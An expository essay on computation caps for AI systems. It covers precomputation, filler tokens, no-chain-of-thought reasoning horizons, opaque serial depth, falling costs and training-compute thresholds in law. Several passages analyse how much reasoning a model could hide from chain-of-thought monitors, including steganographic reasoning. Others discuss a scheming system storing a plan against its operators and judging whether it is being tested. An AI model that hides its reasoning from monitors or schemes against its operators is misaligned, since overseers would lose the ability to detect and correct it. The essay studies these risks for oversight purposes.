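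On two sets of problems, models that had prepared notes on the background needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. The models are now old, and one of them, OpenAI's o1, gained little. With the largest token budgets on the simpler problems, the ordinary method was slightly more accurate, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the notes contained distracting material. Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background, because advance work on other questions is wasted.

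Writing notes before a question arrives can shorten the answer but increase the total number of tokens. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of notes, which shorten each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200. One question then takes 5,200 tokens instead of 1,000, while ten questions take 7,000 instead of 10,000. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, asking ten questions about the same background reduced the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5, compared with asking one. That figure counts each token written after the question as ten times as expensive as one written before, on the grounds that fast responses cost more to provide.

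### Libraries of methods and plans

Notes about one document help only with that document. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) instead had a model collect general methods from its own reasoning. After solving a problem, the model reviewed its solution and wrote short instructions for steps that might be useful again. One instruction was to subtract the overlap when adding the probabilities of two events. The model later used this instruction to avoid counting a pair of fives twice when finding the probability that the product of two dice is a multiple of 5.

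Models used up to 46% fewer reasoning tokens on mathematics problems, with equal or better accuracy, when their prompts included relevant instructions from a library prepared in advance. Preparing the library took far more tokens than any one answer saved. For one set of competition problems, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 60 earlier problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per solution, so it could use up to about 16 million tokens before reviewing any of them. This process produced 1,457 instructions, and the system gave the model 40 of them for each new problem.

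Those 40 instructions appear in the prompt, where an operator can count them. Didolkar and colleagues then removed them by training other models on solutions written with the instructions' help, and testing those models with only the question. These models were more accurate than models trained on ordinary solutions, and used fewer tokens. The methods were now in the parameters, so the work of discovering them no longer appeared in any token count at the time of use.

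Agents can store plans in a similar way. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes the plan from a successful job, removes details such as names and numbers, and files it under a keyword. When a new job has the same keyword, a small model adapts the stored plan. Otherwise, a large model writes a new one. Across five sets of tasks, the system halved the cost on average and kept 96.6% of the accuracy. On one set, of varied research tasks, the cost fell from $69.02 to $16.27, while accuracy fell from 37.6% to 37.0%. Part of the saving comes from using a cheaper model, so the fall in computation may differ from the fall in price.

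Storing complete answers worked less well than storing plans. In tests, a system that reused an old answer whenever a new question was similar enough often returned the wrong one. A request to summarise a dataset needs a different answer for each dataset, even if the wording is identical. A plan can be reused because it leaves the details to be filled in, but the agent still has to read the new data and carry out the plan, which limits how much work storage can replace.

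### A budget is relative to what the system already has

The minimum computation a system needs when it runs therefore depends on the parameters, tables, notes and plans it starts with. Saying that finding a 60-bit key needs 2^40 steps is meaningless without specifying what is already in storage. For a language model, a 1,000-token budget may be more than enough or too small, depending on what its developers trained it to do. If the agent keeps a memory, the minimum can also change from one day to the next.

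This also weakens the safety argument for a tight cap, because a system can store a plan against its operators like any other result. Reading a stored plan takes much less computation than making one, so a cap would have to leave even less spare computation to prevent it. The system would still have to watch for an opportunity in the way Carlsmith described, because that depends on what the operators are doing at the time.

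An operator could delete the memory and start every run from the same state. This would make the budget reproducible and prevent work from carrying over between runs, but it wouldn't remove anything that training put into the parameters.

### Counting training and storage too

The obvious solution is to count the earlier work towards the budget. Cryptographers have had to consider this because their definitions of security usually limit only the attack itself, not the preparation for it. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) shows how misleading this can be. Breaking P-256, a widely used cryptographic system, should take about 2^128 steps. With the right table, an attack takes about 2^86 steps, but preparing the table takes about 2^170, over four trillion times as many as the ordinary attack. This is not a practical threat, but under the usual definition it makes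 P-256 far weaker than people believe.

Some of these definitions already add the program's length to its running time, but that doesn't rule out this attack, because its table has only about 2^86 entries. Bernstein and Lange recommended multiplying the chip's area by its running time, which counts an attack's memory for as long as the attack runs. In *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks*, Michael Wiener also looks for a single measure that combines steps and memory.

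Counting memory in this way removes most of the benefit of Hellman's tables. For N = 2^60, each table holds 2^20 entries in memory for about 2^20 steps, which counts as 2^40. Using all 2^20 tables brings the total to 2^60, the same as trying every key, and that excludes storing the tables between uses.

Storage can be counted, but the preparation still has to be divided among its uses, and whether each share is small depends on the actual number of uses. Bernstein and Lange reject the argument that preparation becomes negligible when there are many uses. In their example, someone uses the P-256 table to attack 2^40 targets, about a trillion. Each attack takes about 2^85 steps, but each target's share of the preparation is 2^130 steps.

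Nobody knows how many answers a language model will give when setting the cap. Suppose training takes 10^25 operations, and each 1,000-token answer takes 26 trillion, as with DeepSeek's Flash. After a billion answers, each one's share of the training is about 380 times the computation for the answer itself. The two are equal only after about 380 billion answers. If training were divided among the answers given so far, the first user's question would be over budget and a later user's identical question would be within it, though the model did the same work for both.

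Dividing the computation among different tasks is harder still. Suppose it takes 60 units of computation to train a model for arithmetic, 80 to train one for translation, and only 100 to train one for both, because both tasks require learning to read. Arithmetic's share could be 60, the amount needed to train for it alone, or 20, the amount needed to add it to a translation model. Choosing a figure in between would be a matter of convention. A general model can perform thousands of overlapping tasks, many of which its developers never listed.

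It is also unclear how far back to count. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned from evaluations that took Stockfish 24 years of processor time to produce. Stockfish's network had learned from the estimates of an earlier version, which relied on rules that people had worked out from playing chess. Language models learn from text written by people and, increasingly, by other models. A full account would include some of the computation that produced those other models.

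An operator can avoid dividing up the computation by setting one limit for the whole project, covering training, storage and a stated number of answers. The minimum for that total is well defined once someone specifies which data and tools don't count toward it. But such a limit doesn't help prevent a system from having spare computation. If the estimate for a training run of 10^25 operations is off by 0.1%, the error is 10^22 operations, enough for Flash to write about 385 million answers.

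## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

A token cap can also miss computation that happens while a model is answering. Effort settings and reasoning budgets affect the tokens a model writes, but the tokens it reads also go through all the network's layers, and each takes about as much arithmetic as a written one. Even with reasoning capped at zero tokens, DeepSeek's Flash uses at least 2,600 trillion operations to read a 100,000-token document and give a one-token answer. By the same rule of thumb, that is enough to write 100,000 reasoning tokens.

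Models need much of their unwritten computation to make sense of the document. To find out whether they can also use it to work on a question, researchers put filler between the question and the answer. Filler is text with no information about the question, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300.

### Filler tokens

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes early results on whether filler text, such as dots, helps models as mostly negative. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced a commercial model's chain of thought with dots and found no benefit. Later researchers got small transformers to use filler, but only by training them to do so on a specific task.

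In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that newer models benefit from filler text without special training. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems and made it answer each one immediately. It got 45% right. When he added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each problem, it got 51% right, about 50 more problems. Repeating the problem several times also gave 51%, and a row of dots gave 50%. Very long filler often lowered the score again.

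A reader suggested that the filler might only signal to the model that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt described the filler differently in the prompt, which made almost no difference. He couldn't rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic, which most of the problems involve. The gain from filler is small compared with the gain from ordinary reasoning. With 12,000 reasoning tokens, the same model solved 91% of the problems.

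Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* and found that the benefit of filler varies widely. Counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 72% to 82%, but GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did slightly worse with the filler. Some of the gains may not come from extra computation. In one test on Qwen3-235B, the researchers prevented the model from using the question while it processed the filler, so it can't have been working on the question at those positions, yet the filler still helped.

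### What models do with the extra positions

Other experiments show models working on the question while they process filler. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations. In a simplified example, x = 51 and y = 2x − 21, and the problem is to find 3y − 79. The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Filler raised the model's accuracy on such problems from 31% to 61%. The filler had to come after the question because a transformer's work on each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones.

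The researchers then translated the network's internal numbers at each layer into the tokens they most resembled. The intermediate values appeared at the filler positions, with earlier values in earlier layers and later values in later ones. Without filler, the model formed the values in the same order at the position where it gave the answer. When it wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to spread a single pass over more positions rather than make the model reason step by step.

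Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model used what it had stored at the filler positions by copying the internal results there from one question to another. The questions took the form "the age at which Mozart died plus 93", and the two questions in each pair added the same number to different facts. With 100 filler dots, the model gave the answer to the question the results were copied from 13% of the time.

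Someone who reads only a model's text can't follow the work it doesn't write down, but someone with access to the network sometimes can. Brauer and colleagues used a second language model to interpret the network's internal numbers and recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. These were simple tasks with known steps, so the method may do worse on ordinary work.

Filler tokens add operations without making the chain of dependent steps much longer. In a 60-layer network, layer 10 can use what layer 9 produced at earlier positions, but layer 9 can't use what layer 10 produced. The answer therefore comes after 60 layers, whether there are 300 filler tokens or none. A reasoning token lengthens the chain because the network produces it at the last layer and then takes it as input at the first.

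### About three minutes of work

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues measured how hard a question can be before models fail to answer it without a chain of thought (CoT). They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions in subjects including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Some tasks required longer answers or several rounds of tool use. The researchers used prompts and restrictions on the output format to prevent the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

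The researchers rated each question's difficulty in two ways:

- **Human time.** This is the average time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some question sets already had such data, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7.
- **Reasoning tokens.** OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model, tried each question eight times. The rating is the number of reasoning tokens in its shortest successful attempt. The researchers dropped any question that it never solved.

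The token rating is an upper bound on o3-mini's token complexity for the question, since a ninth attempt might have been shorter.

For each model, Ward and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of the difficulty. Such a curve can be written as

1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for a question and b sets how steeply success falls as questions get harder. The horizon, h, is the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. It isn't a ceiling. If h is three minutes and b is 1, the model still answers a third of six-minute questions and a fifth of twelve-minute ones.

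GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon. Without any reasoning tokens, it could answer about half the questions that take a person about three minutes, or that take o3-mini about 1,500 reasoning tokens. OpenAI has since released stronger models, whose horizons are probably longer.

The horizon in human time has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 167 to 691 days. At that rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of 15 over four years, while the ends of the interval give factors of about 430 and 4. The token horizon doubled every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days, though that interval leaves out uncertainty in the token ratings.

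For comparison, METR found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks when models could reason in writing. The two trends diverged after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues attribute this to written reasoning, which they say has produced most of the capability gains since.

Memorised answers could inflate the horizon, because they take no reasoning. Greenblatt had found signs of memorisation in well-known sets of competition problems. Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of them right immediately, and its success was unrelated to their difficulty. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their tests include some factual recall, but they think enough of the questions require reasoning to make the result a good, if imperfect, measure of reasoning.

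They describe the result as a lower bound on how much reasoning models could do without writing it down. Reasoning models rarely have to answer so abruptly, and better prompts might improve their scores. The figure also excludes reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that models can learn to do this, but that it is much harder than learning to hide a message. Memorisation inflates the estimate, however, so the lower bound is a judgement and has not been proved.

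Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or to judge whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough to plan a long-term bid for power or to decide, for strategic reasons, to behave well in training. In Carlsmith's terms, a model might be able to make some of a schemer's individual checks without writing anything down, even if it couldn't work out the whole strategy that way.

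Further scaling will probably let models work out more without writing it down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design also improve this kind of reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

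### The longest chain of hidden steps

An upper limit on unwritten reasoning has to come from the network's design. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes one based on circuit depth. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps it can carry out without an intermediate result that people can read, such as a token of text.

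To make this exact, they treat the network as a circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. The network's depth is

min over C of max over P in C of length(P),

where C is any circuit that computes the same outputs as the network, and P is any path through that circuit. The number of gates in C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without that limit, a huge lookup table could make a long computation look short.

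Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Every unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. The hidden units then replace any negative total with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
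| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The first hidden layer has only one input, so it needs no additions. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two steps. The network performs 47 operations in total, with a depth of 9. With eight units in each hidden layer instead of four, it would perform 159 operations, but the depth would rise only to 11.

The same method gives much larger figures for Google's Gemma 3 models. In these formulas, T is the length of the text in tokens.

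| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. According to the formulas, adding 300 filler tokens to a 1,000-token prompt increases the largest model's arithmetic by about 30% but its depth by only about eight steps.

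Depth matters because theorists believe that some tasks can't be done in a short chain of steps, however many operations run in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give one type of planning as an example. If a task needs a longer chain than one pass allows, an ordinary language model has to write some of the intermediate results in its text. But the bounds don't show which real tasks need a longer chain. Many of the steps in a chain of 11,662 just add up numbers inside a layer, so the chain represents fewer than 11,662 thoughts.

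### Why the figures are only upper bounds

The definition is based on the shallowest circuit that computes the same outputs, and finding that circuit is probably infeasible, for much the same reasons as finding the smallest one. The network's design gives an upper bound on the depth, which a careful person can often lower by working it out by hand. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives an upper bound of 5,728, while the calculation by hand gives 4,490. The calculator sometimes counts an addition as a separate step when it could be part of a larger sum.

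In November 2026 Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, reduced the bound for the same model to 1,954. They did this partly by changing the rules. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can sometimes do the work of several. They also limit the circuit to 10^26 gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, internal width d and a text of S tokens, their approximation is

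L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count.

A depth figure is therefore meaningful only with a stated set of rules, and even then a high figure can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure is unusually high in Sheffield and colleagues' comparison because the model repeatedly rescales groups of 16 numbers. The rescaling adds 12,200 steps but uses no learned parameters, so it couldn't carry out any dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider it a flaw in their definition that these steps count.

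### What counts as readable text

The Redwood paper mainly aims to settle which points in a computation count as readable. Under its measure, NLS depth, a model's tokens count if they meet three conditions. The model must have originally learned to produce them by imitating material people can understand, including code and images. Developers must not have added new tokens or other outputs without a meaning people can understand. And they must not have altered the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, such as a code for its internal numbers.

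Under these conditions, a chain of thought counts as readable even if later training garbles it. Sheffield et al. chose this deliberately, so that a company can work out a model's NLS depth from its plans before training the model. But a model with a low NLS depth can still write reasoning nobody can follow. Sheffield et al. recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of what people can learn from a model's reasoning.

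No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. They estimate that depth grows by about 22% a year under current trends, doubling every three to four years. Models' time horizon without a chain of thought has doubled about once a year, so most of its growth probably comes from making better use of each pass rather than from longer passes.

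### Designs that skip the text

Some designs let a network continue reasoning without producing a token. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before each token, so repeating the whole pass four times quadruples the depth. In latent reasoning, the network feeds its internal numbers back into its first layer in place of a token. A thousand such steps give a thousand times the depth of one pass, while the count of reasoning tokens may stay at zero. If a model can also save internal numbers in lasting memory and build on them later, its size no longer limits the depth.

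The bound on DiffusionGemma's depth depends heavily on whether people can read the internal numbers it passes between steps. Google's model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, passing both tokens and internal numbers from each step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) estimates a depth of up to 608,016 if people can't read the internal numbers, which is 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read them, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

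Engels and colleagues favour the lower figure. They replaced the model's internal numbers with a few likely tokens at each position, and it did just as well on their tests. Most of the more likely tokens were recognisable guesses at the final text. Sheffield and colleagues still assign the model a high depth, because its internal numbers never had to correspond to anything people can understand. They also expect such readings to become less reliable as models grow.

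The same question arose for a leading commercial model in September 2026, when reports said that OpenAI's Astra used "recurrent depth", a form of looping. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes fears that this was a step towards models whose reasoning nobody can read. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

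This rules out the very large increases that latent reasoning could bring, but outsiders can't check the figure because OpenAI hasn't published either design. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At the recent rate of growth, ordinary transformers would take at least three years to double in depth.

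## How quickly does a measured minimum go out of date?

The depth of ordinary transformers grows slowly, but the computation needed to get an answer of a given quality falls much faster. A measured minimum is only the computation used by the best method known when the measurement was made. For example, the successful AISI runs that used the fewest tokens came from models released no later than April 2026, and a newer model may need fewer. Similarly, the best known exponent for 3SUM was 2 until October.

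### The price of a fixed score

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. Both work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

Each model has a curve relating the cost of its reasoning to its score. 虎嗅网's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026) explains that Epoch AI overlaid these curves and found the lowest cost of each score at each date. This cost covers the whole answer, not just the price per token.

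In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75% on the GPQA Diamond science questions was an OpenAI model that cost about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. That is a fall of roughly 80-fold a year, typical for a score that models have only just reached. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competition and better technology bring the price down. The slowdown might also mean that costs are approaching a minimum, but prices alone aren't enough to establish this.

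### How much of the fall is less computation?

A task's price can fall even if it takes as much computation as before, because chips get cheaper and companies may accept lower profits or sell at a loss. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, then measured the trend among models that offered the best score for their price.

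To estimate the effect of competition, they compared all models with open-weight ones. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the hardware. They then removed the fall in hardware costs, about 30% a year, and attributed the rest to better algorithms, a category that includes better training data and more efficient network designs.

| Cause of the fall in price | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
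|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Less computation per answer | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The figures for computation are what remained after the other two adjustments, not counts of operations, and their 90% confidence intervals are wide, at 1.5 to 6.8 for science and 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics. The hardware figure is easier to check. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's recent GB300 chip gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, an improvement of roughly 1.5-fold a year. If hardware accounts for 1.4-fold of Roodman and Bye's 13-fold, competition and reduced computation together account for about ninefold.

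The split matters because all three causes loosen a cap set in dollars, while a cap set in operations loosens only when an answer takes less computation.

Other ways of measuring prices give much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that, after adjusting for quality, prices fell by about half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used enough extra tokens to cancel the lower price per token. Zhu's index follows prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. The cheapest model is the better guide to a minimum, although most customers may use far more expensive ones.

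The cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark has meanwhile risen 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. An operator can therefore keep lowering the cap if a fixed standard is enough, but has to keep raising it to get the best possible answers.

### Training compute falls too

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly the computation needed to train a model of a given ability declines. No single benchmark can compare weak old models with strong new ones, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

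They then related a model's ability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k is the benefit of more computation, and b rises as training methods improve. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The training compute needed for a fixed ability therefore falls by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The estimate depends heavily on k. Using only the second Llama generation gives fourfold a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50.

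Ho and colleagues also had to assume that better methods save the same proportion of computation at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why this may be wrong. In his invented example, a design that activates only part of the network for each token saves 10% of the computation in a run of 10^20 operations but 75% in a run of 10^25. If many improvements work like this, small developers benefit less from them than the largest companies do.

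### What a fixed cap allows after two years

The table shows how far a cap set at today's measured minimum and left unchanged would exceed the new minimum after two years at each rate.

| Estimate | What falls | Yearly fall | Cap divided by new minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted price across the market | 2.1-fold | 4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Computation per answer | 3-fold | 9 |
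| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed ability | 6-fold | 36 |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest price of a fixed score | 13-fold | 169 |

If the minimum falls threefold a year, a task that needs 1,000 operations today will need about 111 in two years, so a cap of 1,000 would leave 889 to spare. A cap meant to exclude scheming would fail much sooner. By Carlsmith's rough estimate, scheming might add 0.1% to the computation, and at the same rate the minimum falls by that much in about eight hours. Improvements come in jumps, so in practice the cap might stay accurate for months and then suddenly become far too loose.

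A new method makes a cap looser only if the capped system can use it. If an operator keeps running the same model with the same prompt and tools, the minimum computation that setup needs stays the same. But the operator would then miss reductions in computation that competitors can use, and would have to measure the minimum again after every upgrade.

### Thresholds on training compute

Some laws set thresholds for the computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer faces extra requirements. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, together with one for the company's revenue, to decide which developers must meet its transparency rules. Companies may exceed either computation threshold if they accept the obligations. Some proposals for international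 agreements would go further and use checks on computing power to slow AI development.

A developer can estimate training compute in advance. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold of 10^25.

A computation budget for one task has to be high enough for the system to finish. An upper bound on the minimum is enough to set the budget, and if it is too low, the operator finds out when the task fails. A training threshold meant to hold back a dangerous ability has to be low enough that no method can produce the ability with less computation. Setting that threshold requires a lower bound on the minimum, and nobody has proved one for any such ability. A threshold set too high is also harder to notice, because a model trained below it may have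 the ability without anyone having tested for it.

Such a threshold becomes less strict each year as training methods improve. If the computation needed falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 2.8 × 10^23 in two years. Regulators would have to lower the threshold 36-fold to still cover that ability.

Increased spending on training, by contrast, puts pressure on regulators to raise their thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either deal with many models or raise their thresholds. Raising them makes sense if the aim is to monitor whichever models are most capable at the time, but not if it is to keep a particular ability from becoming available.

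### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations in training, and many had used considerably less (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text.

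According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. It expects this to affect its own models more than most, because it believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Outsiders can't check that belief, since the leading companies usually keep their training figures secret.

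At sixfold a year, better methods would cancel out a tenfold reduction in the threshold in about 15 months.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less computation than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters may be large enough. A commenter replied that, because the disclosure said "most", Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more than 10^26. Even so, regulators relying on public estimates would have misjudged how much computation many of the others used.

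### More computation after training

Training thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses when it answers, which can partly replace training. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that might perform as well as one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much computation per answer. This is plausible given Ruiloba Portilla's estimate that offsetting a tenfold cut in training computation takes about 25 times as much computation per answer. At that rate, offsetting a thousandfold cut would take about 16,000 times as much.

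Few people could afford that for every question, but someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon might need only a few answers. But performance often stops improving no matter how much more computation a model gets, and getting past that plateau takes further research.

Developers can also use long reasoning during training, by teaching a second model to give equally good answers without it. This computation counts towards the EU's threshold, but Ord points out that the Act requires oversight only when a company puts the model on the EU market. A company could therefore use a much stronger model internally before the rules apply. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's data cover three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the last was clearly more capable than anything the company had released.

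### A filter instead of a minimum

Ord doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon compute thresholds. Models trained with a lot of computation can also reason for longer, so the most capable models will probably still be among those with the most training. The report suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models trained to use a lot of computation when answering. That would catch more of the relevant models but make the rules more complicated.

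*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds as a way to find models that deserve a closer look. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator and have the model tested, and the results would help decide what safeguards the model needs. The paper recommends updating the thresholds as the technology changes and combining them with other measures.

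A threshold used this way only has to pick out a manageable number of models that are more likely than others to be dangerous, so it doesn't have to be a minimum. Any harmless models above the threshold are evaluated unnecessarily, and regulators need another way to cover any dangerous models below it. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office designate a model based on its capabilities, whatever its training compute, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

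Kaplan discusses an alternative that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November. Companies would set limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A more efficient training method can't get around such a limit, because the limit applies to what the model has learned, not to the computation used. But pretraining loss doesn't measure abilities that a model gains from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, so companies would still have to test them separately.

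## How are limits set when the minimum is unknown?

Engineers in other fields routinely set limits on computation without knowing a task's minimum. The computer that fires a car's airbag has only milliseconds to decide, so its designers must show in advance that its program always finishes in time. They look for the program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on a particular processor.

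Because of the halting problem, no procedure can find the longest running time of every program. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in their 2008 survey, *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, that engineers avoid this obstacle by restricting how they write programs. To ensure that a program always stops, they set a maximum number of repetitions for every loop and either limit how many times functions can call themselves or forbid it.

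At the time of the survey, most companies ran a program on many inputs and recorded the longest time, which can miss the worst case. To guarantee a limit, an analysis tool examines the code without running it. The tool maps the possible routes through the code, calculates an upper bound on how many times each loop can repeat, works out how long each instruction can take on the processor being used, and adds up the times along the slowest route.

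Suppose a loop reads 100 sensor values. Each repetition takes 100 processor cycles, plus 60 if the value isn't in the cache, the processor's small, fast memory. If the tool can't determine which values will be in the cache, it has to allow 160 cycles for each, or 16,000 in total. If half the values are always there, the program never takes more than 13,000 cycles, so the limit is 23% too high.

Published comparisons found overestimates of 20% to 30% in 1995, 15% in 2002 and 30% to 50% in 2005. The methods improved over that decade, but the delay for fetching a value that isn't in the cache grew from 4 cycles to as many as 200, so each uncertainty added more to the total. Assuming the slowest outcome for every instruction isn't always safe. On one Motorola processor, finding an instruction in the cache can make the whole program slower, because the processor then has time to start on a wrongly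 predicted branch and fill the cache with useless instructions.

### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum is a network of computers that run programs called smart contracts. Anyone can write one, so the network can't rely on programmers to limit their loops. It meters every operation in a unit called gas. In an example from ethereum.org's *Gas and fees*, a program stores the number 42. Starting the transaction uses 21,000 gas and writing to a new storage slot uses 22,100, while putting a number in temporary memory uses only 3. The total is about 43,100.

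The sender sets a gas limit for each transaction. With a limit of 50,000, this transaction would finish and the sender would get back about 6,900 gas. If the gas runs out partway through, the network undoes the program's changes but keeps the fee.

Senders rarely work out the limit by hand. go-ethereum (2023), a widely used program for connecting to the network, finds one by trial. It runs the transaction on a copy of the network's current data with the highest limit allowed. If that succeeds, it tries limits between the gas used and that maximum until it finds the smallest that works. The result can be more than the final charge, because the network refunds some gas only at the end. According to a comment in the code, a perfect estimate is "a bit pointless", since conditions may change before the real run and wallets usually add 20% to 25%.

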